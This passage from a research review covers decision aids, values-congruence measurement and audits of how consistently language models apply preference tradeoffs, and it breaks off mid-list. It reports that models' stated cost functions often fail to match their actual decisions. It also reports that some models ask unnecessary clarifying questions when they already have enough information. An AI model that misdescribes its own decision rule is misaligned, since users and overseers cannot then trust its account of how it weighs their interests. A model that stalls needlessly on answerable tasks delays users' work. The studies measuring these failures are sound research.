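The ratio of 1.75 combines knowledge with values, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that aids help people act on their values. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* examined 86 earlier trials and found that only 13 reported whether choices agreed with values. Six of those 13 used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, a questionnaire under which a choice is a success only if the person knows enough about the option and acts in line with their attitude towards it. Suppose 40 out of 100 people know enough after reading a leaflet and 70 out of 100 after using an aid,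 and 80 per cent of the knowledgeable people in each group act on their attitude. There are then 32 successes in the leaflet group and 56 in the aid group, a ratio of 1.75, even though the aid has not brought choices closer to values.

Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values*, examined whether decision aids help patients make choices that match their values. They found only a small positive effect and thought that the existing measures needed improvement. In some trials, an aid can add little because most people make consistent choices without one. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, a review, found one study that measured whether choices matched values. In that study, 94.2 per cent of the people who used the aid made consistent choices, compared with 92.7 per cent of those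 who did not use it.

Jordan (2024) points out in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* that no trial in the Cochrane review measured preference-linked health outcomes. To measure these, researchers would have to follow patients long enough to see whether they got the results they had said they wanted. If a patient chose a treatment mainly to keep working, for example, researchers would check whether the patient was still working a year later. There was also too little evidence on whether patients stuck with the option they chose.

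### Adding an exercise to the information

A trial that compares a whole decision aid with usual care cannot separate the effect of the values clarification exercise from the effect of the information. The meta-analysis by Witteman and colleagues separates the two effects by including only trials that tested the exercise independently of the rest of the aid. They screened 30,648 records and found 33 articles describing trials of 43 values clarification methods.

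The main outcome is *values congruence*, the agreement between the option a person chooses and the values they expressed. Only 11 of the 43 trials reported it in a form that could be pooled. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 6). This means about one in 25 people who do such an exercise makes a congruent choice because of it.

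The other pooled outcome is *decisional conflict*, measured with a 16-item questionnaire on how uncertain, uninformed, unsupported and unclear about their values people feel. In 14 trials, the exercises reduced it by 0.20 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who did the exercise would report less conflict than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the exercise had no effect. The results varied considerably more between trials than those for congruence did.

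Both effects are small, but averaging over 43 methods obscures how much the methods differ. Some ask patients to list pros and cons on a sheet of paper, while others use software to infer weights from a series of choices. For AI advice, the most relevant comparison is between exercises that calculate which option fits and those that leave this to the patient.

### How much evidence favours the calculation

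Witteman and colleagues found that multicriteria decision analysis, the type of method that calculates the fit, led to more congruent choices than other methods did (P = 0.01). They found no significant difference between methods on decisional conflict (P = 0.05), but the methods may well differ on that outcome too. The published test statistics are consistent with a comparison of three groups of methods for each outcome, which would give P values of about 0.010 for congruence and 0.048 for decisional conflict.

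The advantage on congruence rests on very few studies. The review's summary of findings gives a values congruence result for only two of the articles on decision analysis. One tested an aid for parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child against flu. The other, *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* (Witteman, Julien and colleagues, 2020), also supplies most of the results for other methods.

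| Exercise | Decision | Participants | Effect on congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Hormone therapy after the menopause | 201 | None |
| Decision analysis | Vaccinating a child against flu | 407 | None |
| Pros and cons | Imaginary colon cancer surgery | 772 | None |
| Rating scales | Imaginary colon cancer surgery | 785 | None |
| Dividing a budget of points | Imaginary colon cancer surgery | 817 | Increase |
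| Decision analysis | Imaginary colon cancer surgery | 1,731 | Increase |

Every increase in the table comes from people imagining the same choice between two operations. Witteman, Julien and colleagues tested 11 strategies in six online experiments with almost 6,700 American adults. They used an imaginary decision for ethical reasons, because they expected some strategies to make decisions worse. Rating scales and pros and cons made people feel less conflicted but did not make their choices more congruent. Strategies that used a mathematical model to show people which option matched their answers increased congruence. They also reduced conflict in the experiments that measured it.

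This is good evidence about one decision. It also suggests that people who rate what matters to them may still fail to combine the ratings into a choice, and that the model helps by combining them. But the wider set of trials gives this explanation little support. Witteman and colleagues found no significant difference in congruence between exercises that showed people what their values implied and exercises that did not, or between exercises that made people face tradeoffs and exercises that did not. With 11 trials, a comparison like this could easily miss a real effect.

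In a newer, more sceptical review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) collected 50 studies, published up to April 2023, of exercises that produce numerical preferences. Only 13 were experiments with a comparison group. Eleven studies assessed in some way whether choices agreed with the elicited preferences, but their methods differed, and only two asked people what they intended to choose both before and after the exercise. Of the seven studies that compared decisional conflict with that of a control group, three found a reduction.

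van Til and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "sparse and mixed". Unlike the earlier review, theirs doesn't find that giving people more personalised information about their preferences makes congruent choices more likely. The two reviews disagree partly because they use different methods. The 2021 review pools results from trials that measured the same outcome, which lets a few large experiments dominate. The 2026 review includes many small development studies and judges them too varied to pool, so it could hardly have confirmed a modest effect.

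The tools often don't meet the requirements of an additive model. Only four of the 50 studies mentioned preferential dependence, the problem in the example of Daniel's noisy flat, as a reason for dropping an attribute. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, Shackley and Rowen, 2025) reviewed 22 tools that infer preferences from choices. Sixteen showed patients how important each attribute was to them, but only five ranked the treatments by how well they matched the patient's preferences.

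### A trial of conjoint analysis

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) compared two exercises with each other and with no exercise. The 282 participants were Dutch adults who had current or past cancer, but not lung cancer. They imagined having an early-stage lung tumour that doctors could treat with surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy. Both treatments offered about the same chance of survival, but surgery gave more certainty that the cancer was gone, while radiotherapy disrupted daily life less in the short term.

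Everyone read the same information. One group of 99 then went straight to the questionnaire. A second group of 95 first ranked six attributes by importance. The remaining 88 did an *adaptive conjoint analysis*, comparing 12 pairs of treatment descriptions and marking on a nine-point scale how strongly they preferred one to the other. The software used each person's earlier answers to pick pairs the person would find nearly equal, which kept the number of comparisons to 12. It then showed participants which attributes mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

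Yılmaz and colleagues expected both exercises to make people feel clearer about their values and less conflicted. Neither did.

| | No exercise | Ranking | Conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict, out of 100 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 24.6 |
| Felt clarity about values, out of 100 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. People in every group already felt clear about their values, so there was little room for improvement.

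The results were different for congruence, meaning agreement between a person's treatment preference and their values. The odds of congruence were about 2.4 times as high after the conjoint exercise as with no exercise, and 1.9 times as high as after ranking. If half of the group without an exercise had congruent preferences, for example, about 70 per cent of the conjoint group would have them.

Yılmaz and colleagues call their measure a proxy and urge caution, with good reason. They added it after collecting the data and built it differently for different groups. In the conjoint group, they predicted each person's preferred treatment from the attribute with the highest calculated utility. In the other two groups, they used the attribute the person had ranked first, or second if survival came first. The people who did no exercise ranked the attributes only after stating their treatment preference,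 so they could have chosen a ranking that justified it.

Timing probably doesn't explain the conjoint group's advantage. The ranking group ranked the attributes before stating a preference and the group without an exercise ranked them afterwards, yet congruence did not differ significantly between the two. The difference in scoring is harder to rule out. The conjoint group differs from the ranking group in both the exercise and how it was scored, so the advantage could come from either.

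A single attribute is also a poor summary of a tradeoff. For a renter with a rent weight of 0.6, flat B is the better choice, but the proxy would classify it as incongruent because flat A is cheaper.

The conjoint exercise also shifted people's preferences towards surgery. On a scale from 0 (surgery) to 10 (radiotherapy), the average preference was 6.3 with no exercise and 5.0 after the conjoint task. Yılmaz and colleagues at one point describe this as a shift towards radiotherapy, but that contradicts both the averages and their own suggestion that the comparisons made the main benefit of surgery easier to see. The exercise may have clarified people's preferences, if they had overlooked something they cared about, or it may equally have drawn their attention to one attribute, as the question formats in the laboratory did.

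The benefit may depend on how good people are with numbers. Among participants who rated themselves as poor with numbers, the conjoint group reported less conflict, clearer values and less mental effort than the group with no exercise. Among those who rated themselves as good with numbers, all three differences were reversed. Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so a new trial is needed to confirm the result. If it holds, the usual assumption that structured questions suit people who are good with numbers is wrong for this format, perhaps because the conjoint exercise lets people react to whole treatments.

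In both sets of experiments, people's feelings about their choices were a poor guide to whether those choices matched their values. In the colon cancer experiments, pros and cons and rating scales made people feel better about their choices, but the choices matched their values no more often. In the lung cancer experiment, the group whose choices best matched their values felt no clearer than the other groups. If developers of an AI adviser measured only whether users felt confident, they could not tell whether an exercise helped users choose according to their values or only made them feel better.

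### Marking a choice against the tool's own answers

All of the congruence results face the same objection. Researchers score a person's choice against values the person expressed in the study, often in the exercise itself. If the exercise distorts those values and leads the person to act on the distorted version, the score goes up.

Suppose 100 renters are choosing between flats A and B. Without advice, 80 pick the flat that is better under their true weights. A hurried questionnaire identifies the better flat for only 70 of them, and its errors are unrelated to the renters' own. If the renters never see the result, 62 of them will choose the flat that scores higher on the questionnaire, 56 because the renter and the questionnaire are both right and 6 because both are wrong. If the adviser instead shows each renter the calculated match and everyone follows it, congruence rises from 62 to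 100 per cent, but the number of renters in the better flat falls from 80 to 70.

If the questionnaire were right for 95 renters, following its result would put those 95 in the better flat. Congruence would again be 100 per cent, so it cannot be used to tell the helpful questionnaire from the harmful one.

Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent advantage of multicriteria methods may reflect "similarities between the process and the outcome", since these methods show people how the options align with what they said. The colon cancer experiments also relied on the assumption that people's values were valid and stable for the few minutes the experiment lasted. The laboratory findings on anchoring and splitting give reason to doubt that assumption.

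A measure of patients' values can be flawed even when the decision aid hasn't influenced it. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, who rated the importance of several values for care at the end of life. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. The ratings had little connection with the treatments people said they would want. The researchers conclude that patients have trouble recognising tradeoffs, but a person can want both things very much without contradiction, and the ratings don't measure how much of one they would give up for the other. If a trial scored congruence against ratings like these, nearly any choice could count as a match or a mismatch, depending on the scoring rule.

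Still, there are reasons not to dismiss the congruence results. Stating values does not automatically produce congruence, since rating scales also have people state their values and did not increase it. The flu vaccination trial shows that people don't always follow a calculated result. Participants in the lung cancer experiment never learned which treatment matched their answers, so they could not have been following a recommendation. Van Til and colleagues also describe a hormone therapy study in which congruence rose after a rating exercise that gave no feedback, although the study had no control group.

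If someone's weights are right but they add them up badly, showing them the sum corrects a real mistake. Someone with Daniel's weights who chooses flat A may have noticed the rent but forgotten to weigh it against the journey, and in that case they should follow the tool. The tools can therefore improve choices despite the objection, but higher congruence is evidence of better choices only to the extent that the elicited values are sound, which congruence alone cannot establish.

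### Less circular measures

The simplest improvement would be to measure everyone's values in the same way, with questions that the exercise does not use. If the exercise asks for ratings, the researchers could score the choice against answers to tradeoff questions instead. A bias in the rating format would then no longer favour the tool.

It is harder to decide when to ask these questions. Asking before the choice gives the control group a values exercise too, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. Asking afterwards lets people adjust their values to fit their choice. Researchers could randomise the timing to test whether it matters. Witteman and colleagues also call for research on whether measuring congruence biases decisions.

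Researchers have not yet agreed on an alternative. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, which describes a computer-based aid, notes that the field has no standard criteria for judging whether a decision agrees with the patient's values. Wickramasekera and colleagues counted over 40 outcomes in evaluations of their 22 tools. Witteman and colleagues want every trial to report four outcomes: decisional conflict, the decision itself, values congruence and regret.

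An advantage of measuring regret is that it doesn't depend on the elicited values. Researchers typically ask people whether they would make the same choice again. But the answer also depends on luck, because a patient who chose well and had a rare complication may regret the choice. It also depends on timing. In one trial in the meta-analysis, an exercise reduced regret only after a year. Unless the trials waited long enough to measure regret, the lack of a difference in the Cochrane review is therefore weaker evidence against decision aids than its high certainty rating suggests. But it gives no sign that the aids' gains in knowledge and felt clarity made people happier with what they chose.

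Health outcomes are further removed from the elicitation, but *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* describes a way to use them. The researchers estimate each patient's preferences by conjoint analysis, measure how closely the doctor's recommendation matches them, and test whether a closer match is associated with better clinical and patient-reported outcomes. If the elicited preferences were noise, the match should not predict these outcomes. An association would not show that the match itself improves outcomes, because patients whose doctors listen to them may do better for other reasons. A trial could address this by randomising which patients receive advice based on their preferences.

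### From patients to users of an AI adviser

Most decision aids leave the final weighing to the patient. The colon cancer experiments suggest that many people make mistakes at this step, which favours an adviser that calculates and shows each option's score. But this scoring also makes errors in the weights more dangerous. Yılmaz and colleagues left it out of their tool and worry that it may steer decisions too much.

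Medical decision aids also differ from AI advisers in that teams of clinicians, patients and researchers usually choose the attributes in advance. In the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed, only three let patients add their own attributes, and two more let them select from a list. A fixed list is workable for a choice between two known treatments. But a renter like Daniel, who needs quiet, could not add it as an attribute in most tools of this kind. An AI adviser can ask what is missing, but it then has to judge each flat on the new attribute without clinical evidence.

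Most of these trials compare a structured exercise with a leaflet, usual care or the same information without the exercise. They therefore don't show whether structured questions work better than a good open conversation with a skilled interviewer, which is what someone designing an AI adviser wants to know.

Witteman and colleagues included five trials of open discussion. They considered the results weak and took this as a sign that unhurried, high-quality conversations are difficult to achieve. In one trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved participants' communication about future care but also increased distress, and it had no effect on decisional conflict. The review lists no result on values congruence for any of the five trials, so they are not evidence that conversation matches choices to values less well than calculation does.

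The most favourable of the five trials tested discussion in 894 women who had heavy menstrual bleeding. Women in the discussion group were less likely to have the more invasive treatment, were more satisfied, and had lower overall care costs. Information alone did not change which treatments women chose. However, clinicians reported more often that consultations ran longer than usual. The extra time is the main practical objection to open conversation, but it matters less for AI advice because time is far scarcer for clinicians than for a chatbot.

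The two approaches may also work better together. In interviews reported in *Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids*, patients and clinicians both expected a values exercise to improve their discussions by helping patients reflect and giving clinicians something specific to ask about. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* describes a pilot trial designed to observe this directly. The trial assigns people aged 60 and over with advanced cancer to either a digital values exercise or a general guide to talking with doctors. Each participant then has two consultations with medical students playing oncologists, and only one of the consultations is built around the patient's values. The researchers will assess how the patient's values come up in the conversation and whether they enter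 into the treatment decision. The published protocol has no results yet.

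## Audits of whether language models apply tradeoffs consistently

A patient decision aid can use ordinary software to add up someone's ratings and get the same total every time. A chatbot that recommends a flat usually has no such step, and weighs rent against distance while it composes an answer to what the renter wrote. Researchers can check this weighing without involving users by giving a model a fixed description of a person and testing whether its answers about that person agree with one another.

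### Two questions that should give the same answer

Ford and colleagues audited six models in this way in July 2026. Each model answers questions on behalf of a person whose wants are set out in a short written description. One description is of an apartment hunter who wants somewhere affordable but would pay "somewhat more" for extra space or a much shorter commute. In one type of question, the model sees an apartment without its rent and gives the most the person would pay for it. In the other, it sees two apartments with their rents and gives the change in the second rent that would make the person indifferent between them. The researchers ask each question 15 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and compare the average answers so that random variation between replies mostly cancels out.

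The two kinds of answer have to agree because a person's gain from a flat is the most they would pay for it minus the rent. Suppose a model estimates that Daniel would pay at most 1,700 for flat A and 2,300 for flat B. At rents of 1,200 and 1,500, he gains 500 from flat A and 800 from flat B, so flat B could cost 300 more before he stopped preferring it. But when asked to compare the flats directly, the same model answers that flat B could cost only 100 more. The two answers differ by 200, about 15 per cent of the average rent, but both favour flat B. If the model had answered that flat B needed to be 50 cheaper for Daniel to prefer it, an adviser relying on that answer would recommend flat A, while one relying on the two maximums would recommend flat B.

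To summarise many such gaps, Ford and colleagues look for the values, one per apartment, that come closest to all the answers at once. In Daniel's case these are 1,767 for flat A and 2,233 for flat B. Each of the three answers is then off by 67, which is 5 per cent of the average rent. This remaining error is the lack of fit. An apartment can have any value, which need not be the sum of the values of its attributes. A model could therefore still pass if it faithfully represented how Daniel's feelings about noise change what a shorter commute is worth to him.

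| Model | Lack of fit, flights | Lack of fit, apartments | Lack of fit, hotels | Comparisons where the two queries disagree | Comparisons where they favour different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
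| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The lack of fit is a percentage of the average price, and the last two columns cover 48 comparisons per model. No model was fully consistent. Ford and colleagues tested nine combinations of domain and description, and five of the models failed all nine. Qwen failed only four, but this is weak evidence that it was more consistent, because its replies varied so much from call to call that a lasting inconsistency was harder to detect. Its lack of fit for hotels was also the worst of any model.

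The hotel figures are high partly because of the test's design. The hotel test has only three rooms, which differ in their star rating, so three values have to account for 23 answers. For apartments, 21 values account for 39 answers, which makes contradictory answers much easier to fit. A low figure for apartments therefore doesn't mean that the answers agreed. GPT-5.5's lack of fit for apartments was 2.2 per cent, yet its two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 14 of 18 comparisons.

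Most of these disagreements would not change a recommendation, because a model can be inconsistent about the size of a preference and still choose the same offer. Claude Opus 4.8's lack of fit for apartments is about $38 a month, which matters only when two apartments are close in value. Llama's is $142, nearly as much as Ruth would lose by taking the wrong apartment.

Ford and colleagues also checked whether the values a model places on small changes add up to the value it places on the whole change. For example, the value of cutting a commute from 50 minutes to 35, plus the value of cutting it from 35 to 20, should equal the value of cutting it from 50 to 20. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 69 per cent of these tests and Qwen failed 6 per cent, though the preferred offer rarely changed. In a small extra test, splitting one change into more steps increased the error. With GPT-OSS, the average error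 grew from 8 per cent of the price at two steps to 36 per cent at sixteen. A system that builds up a renter's preferences from many small comparisons could accumulate the same error.

The audit measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they match the preferences of the person it stands in for. It also has no human baseline, because nobody has put the same questions to those people. The models may be no less consistent than people, who also contradicted themselves in the laboratory experiments.

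Some failures may come from the test or the descriptions rather than from the model. The test assumes that money is worth the same to a person at every price, which is wrong for someone on a tight budget. If Ruth cannot pay more than 1,300 for any flat, she could truthfully give 1,300 as her maximum for two flats even if she prefers one of them. The descriptions are also vague. "Somewhat more" contains no price, so the model has to guess one each time, and its guess may vary from question to question.

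### Following costs stated in numbers

Giving the model the tradeoff in numbers removes that ambiguity. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using four diagnosis tasks covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The model reads a case and diagnoses the condition, rules it out or defers the decision. A *cost function* assigns a number to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

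Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60 per cent, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so the model should diagnose. The penalties play the same part as a renter's weights do in choosing a flat.

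Yamin and colleagues first estimate the costs a model acts on when the prompt specifies none. They ask the model for the probability of illness in one conversation and for a decision in another. They then fit a logit model, the kind used to recover a person's weights from a discrete-choice experiment, to find the costs that best explain the decisions. Next, they add a cost function to the prompt and fit the logit model again. If a model initially treats a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt specifies eight times, a shift to four times counts as halfway.

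The prompts usually moved the models towards the target, but by unpredictable amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was the most likely to land near the target, GPT-5 with minimal effort tended to fall short, and Llama 4 Scout tended to overshoot. A minority of prompts moved the implied costs away from the target. This happened in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 at high effort and 25 per cent at minimal effort, and most often for DeepSeek R1.

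A user might try to check an adviser by asking which tradeoff it is using. Yamin and colleagues also tested this approach. They asked each model for the costs it would apply, then calculated the share of its decisions that followed from a given set of costs and the model's own probabilities.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's probability estimate in the prompt |
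|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because they are derived from the same decisions they are used to explain, but even allowing for that, the costs the models reported explained their decisions poorly. In the diabetes task, the costs that GPT-5 reported at minimal effort matched none of its decisions. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help. An adviser that tells Daniel it is giving rent and commute equal weight may not be doing so.

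The models came much closer to a stable rule when the prompt included a probability, as the last column of the table shows. But including the probability also changed the rule. The models deferred less, as though deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis, although the prompt didn't say how bad either would be. New information about the options can thus change the tradeoff itself, which an additive model with fixed weights would not allow.

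These results assume that the probability a model reports matches its belief. Yamin and colleagues checked this by averaging five reports per case, which changed the baseline cost ratios by less than 2 per cent. A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2025, and later ones may follow a stated cost function more closely. The study is still clearer evidence than Ford and colleagues' audit that models can fail to apply a tradeoff, because its prompts specified the tradeoff exactly.

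### What a few words about the user do to the tradeoff

A user's prompt is more likely to contain a line about who they are or a record of their past choices than a cost function. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how such information changes a model's tradeoffs by giving three models 240 choices between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone and cancellation terms. The paper then used a logit model to estimate the implied *willingness to pay* for each feature, which is the feature's effect on the choice divided by the effect of one dollar of price.

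They compared the results with Masiero and colleagues' 2015 estimates for human guests. With no information about the user, the models' estimated willingness to pay was lower than the guests' for a harbour view, higher for free cancellation and much higher for access to the hotel club. The guests' values are only a reference point, since there is no correct price for a view. The more interesting result is how much the figures changed when the prompt described the user.

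| Willingness to pay for club access, HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all guests) |
| Student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | always took the cheaper room | 411 (leisure) |
| Business traveller, company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |

The human business travellers valued club access about 25 per cent more than the leisure travellers did. The models changed far more, from nearly ignoring comfort for leisure travel to nearly ignoring price for business travel. Gemini's figure of HK$92,562 is so high because price had almost no effect on its choices, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The figure doesn't mean that Gemini would spend that much, as no room cost over HK$3,200.

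The wording of the descriptions explains part of this. The prompt said that the student wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", and that the business traveller's company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. A model that ignored price for the business traveller was arguably following the prompt. Past choices are a fairer test. When the prompt showed three earlier decisions in which the user had taken the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three such choices suggest that the user cares less about price, but they are compatible with a wide range of tradeoffs, and the models' responses reflected an extreme one. A single example of a cheap choice even raised most of GPT-4o's willingness-to-pay values.

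More information did not always make the figures more extreme. Llama valued club access at a plausible HK$181 when given both the student description and three cheap choices, whereas the description alone had produced a negative value. Combining the business description with three expensive choices made Gemini prefer higher prices outright, as if a more expensive room had to be more comfortable.

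The tradeoffs also shifted when only the description of the room changed. The original prompts explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails, and removing that explanation cut the average value of club access roughly in half for all three models. Adding a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some of this may be sensible, because a buyer told only about "club access" may not know that it includes breakfast. But the passage about boats and sunsets is mostly salesmanship. A landlord who wrote three sentences about a flat's balcony could change an adviser's estimate of what the balcony is worth to Ruth, though she had said nothing new.

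Reusens and colleagues dropped several smaller models because their choices did not yield usable values. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, always picked whichever room came first. The larger models still showed some preference for one position, so a developer who lets a model choose directly should at least present the options in both orders.

### When the stated preferences leave the choice open

All of these tests require the model to give an answer, but sometimes the better response is that the person hasn't said enough. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognize such cases. They gave four models a person's ranking of items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking determines the answer if one bundle is at least as good as the other item by item, but not if one contains the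 person's first and fourth choices and the other the second and third. A ranking doesn't show how much better each item is than the next.

The models were almost always right when the ranking settled the answer, but they almost never pointed out when it didn't. With complete rankings of 50 items, GPT-5.2 identified the question as open in 17 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did. Instead, they nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was the bundle's only item and the other bundle had about 20. Hosseini and colleagues also tried crediting answers that stated this rule as an assumption, but that raised no model's score by more than 17 percentage points, because the models mostly applied the rule without stating it.

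A model with the same habit would recommend flat A to Daniel because he said rent worries him more than the commute, no matter how much he would pay for the shorter journey.

Letting models answer "not enough information" helps them identify unanswerable questions, but it can also lead them to give that answer to answerable ones. In another test, Hosseini and colleagues listed comparisons between pairs of items, then asked about two items that a chain of those comparisons might or might not connect. In open-ended answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom said that a pair had no connection. In some cases Claude or Gemini answered as if the user had made a typing error, or favoured the item that beat more of the others. In a multiple-choice version that included "not enough information", all four models identified almost every unconnected pair. But on a set of pairs that long chains did connect, Claude's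 accuracy fell from 100 to 33 per cent because it now chose that option even when the comparisons provided the answer.

Letting the models write and run code removed the errors that came from long lists, but their answers to the open bundle comparisons were always wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program. Moving the calculation outside the model therefore protects against bad arithmetic but not against a tradeoff that the model has made up.

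Newer models have been more prone to ask unnecessary questions. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li and colleagues tested their rule for when to ask on pairs of tasks that look alike but call for different responses. In one apartment task, four people have each ranked four apartments, and the model has to choose the apartment whose lowest rank from any person is highest. One comparison is missing from the first person's ranking. In one version of the task, the missing comparison is between that person's second and third choices, and the same apartment wins either way. In the other version, it is between their third and last choices, and the winner depends on the answer, so the model should ask only in this version.

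GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6 per cent of 4,320 tasks, and got both halves of a pair right in 85.6 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Once GPT-6 Astra had asked a necessary question or proposed a change to the constraints, it nearly always used the reply correctly, completing 99 per cent of 540 such tasks in a separate test.

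The models Hosseini and colleagues tested answered too readily, while those Li and colleagues tested asked questions too readily. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. The first study's open-ended questions gave no hint that an answer might be impossible, while the second study's prompts listed asking among the permitted responses. This explanation fits what happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the first study added an option to abstain. The tasks and the generations of models also differ, which may explain some of the difference.

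Li and colleagues' own comparisons confirm that the wording of the request matters. In a further set of 540 pairs, they matched the two halves more closely so that superficial features could not reveal the answer. GPT-6 Astra then handled only 44 per cent of the pairs with a missing preference correctly, but 98 per cent when the prompt specified what each kind of response had to contain. Asking for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, also helped on the main tasks. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5 got 89 per cent of pairs right, up from 74 per cent.

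Working through the possibilities this way is easy when there are only two, as in every preference task that Li and colleagues set. But Daniel's rent weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and he might also care about something he hasn't mentioned. A model has to work out which preferences he might plausibly have before it can tell whether its uncertainty about him matters. In the benchmark, the prompts already listed the possible preferences.

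## Tests of structured prompts and outside calculation

An adviser that already knows Daniel's preferences still has to turn them into a choice. In one design, a language model reads his description and the two listings and reasons to a recommendation. In a second, the prompt makes the model list the attributes, score each flat on them and combine the scores before it answers. In a third, the model only translates Daniel's words into weights or limits, and an ordinary program ranks the flats. Researchers have tested all three designs, mostly by giving the model the preferences at the start, so it doesn't have to discover them.

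### Stating the preference and letting the model choose

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest design on decisions about which casualty to treat. The model's standing instructions defined one attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion, and asked for a high or low degree of it. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person trying to stop him, and the thief is worse injured. With no instruction about values, the model Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first. When the instructions asked for high "moral desert", which favours the more deserving patient, it chose the other person.

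A model that isn't given a target makes the same choice whether the right answer is the high or the low option, so it scores about 50 per cent. With the target in the prompt, four models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent. The larger of the two tested versions of Kaleido, a model built to rate how much an option agrees with a given value, scored 83 per cent.

The same method improved accuracy much less on opinion surveys, where the prompt contained a respondent's region, education or income. The average gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points. For people earning over $100,000, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent. The prompt gave their income rather than their preferences, so the model had to guess what high earners think, much as the models in the hotel study guessed what business travellers would pay.

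Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues compared prompting with an older kind of algorithm in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). Each problem offered four health insurance options, and the task was to pick the one that suited a person with a risk tolerance of 0, 0.5 or 1. The older algorithm looked up similar choices among 5,000 solved cases, estimated the risk tolerance each option implied, and picked the option closest to the target. The language models answered five times from a description of the target person and five times from descriptions of people with the other two risk tolerances. Answers based on those other people counted as votes against the options chosen.

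The algorithm and GPT-4 both scored 89.2 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 89.5, across 1,000 problems for each of the three people. But the language models were nearly perfect for the two people at the extremes of risk tolerance and weaker for the moderate one, for whom the algorithm did better. Mainali and colleagues suspect that it is hard to describe moderate risk tolerance without using words that also describe the extremes. Their voting scheme may also have contributed, because negative votes count against the moderate person's best plan when it is also the cautious person's.

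The algorithm takes risk tolerance as a number, so it could handle 0.4 and 0.6 as easily as 0.5. Numerical precision also matters for renters with rent weights of 0.6 and 0.7, who would probably describe themselves in similar words but should choose different flats. The insurance test involves only one attribute, so it can't show which method better handles a tradeoff between several. It also covers only three invented people, and a neural network supplied the risk levels that determined the right answers.

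### Prescribing the steps

An early attempt to make a model follow decision theory came from Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*. Their method is for choices with uncertain outcomes, such as which fruit a farmer should plant, and has four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the farmer's revenue, with a few plausible values for each.
2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and software converts the ratings into probabilities.
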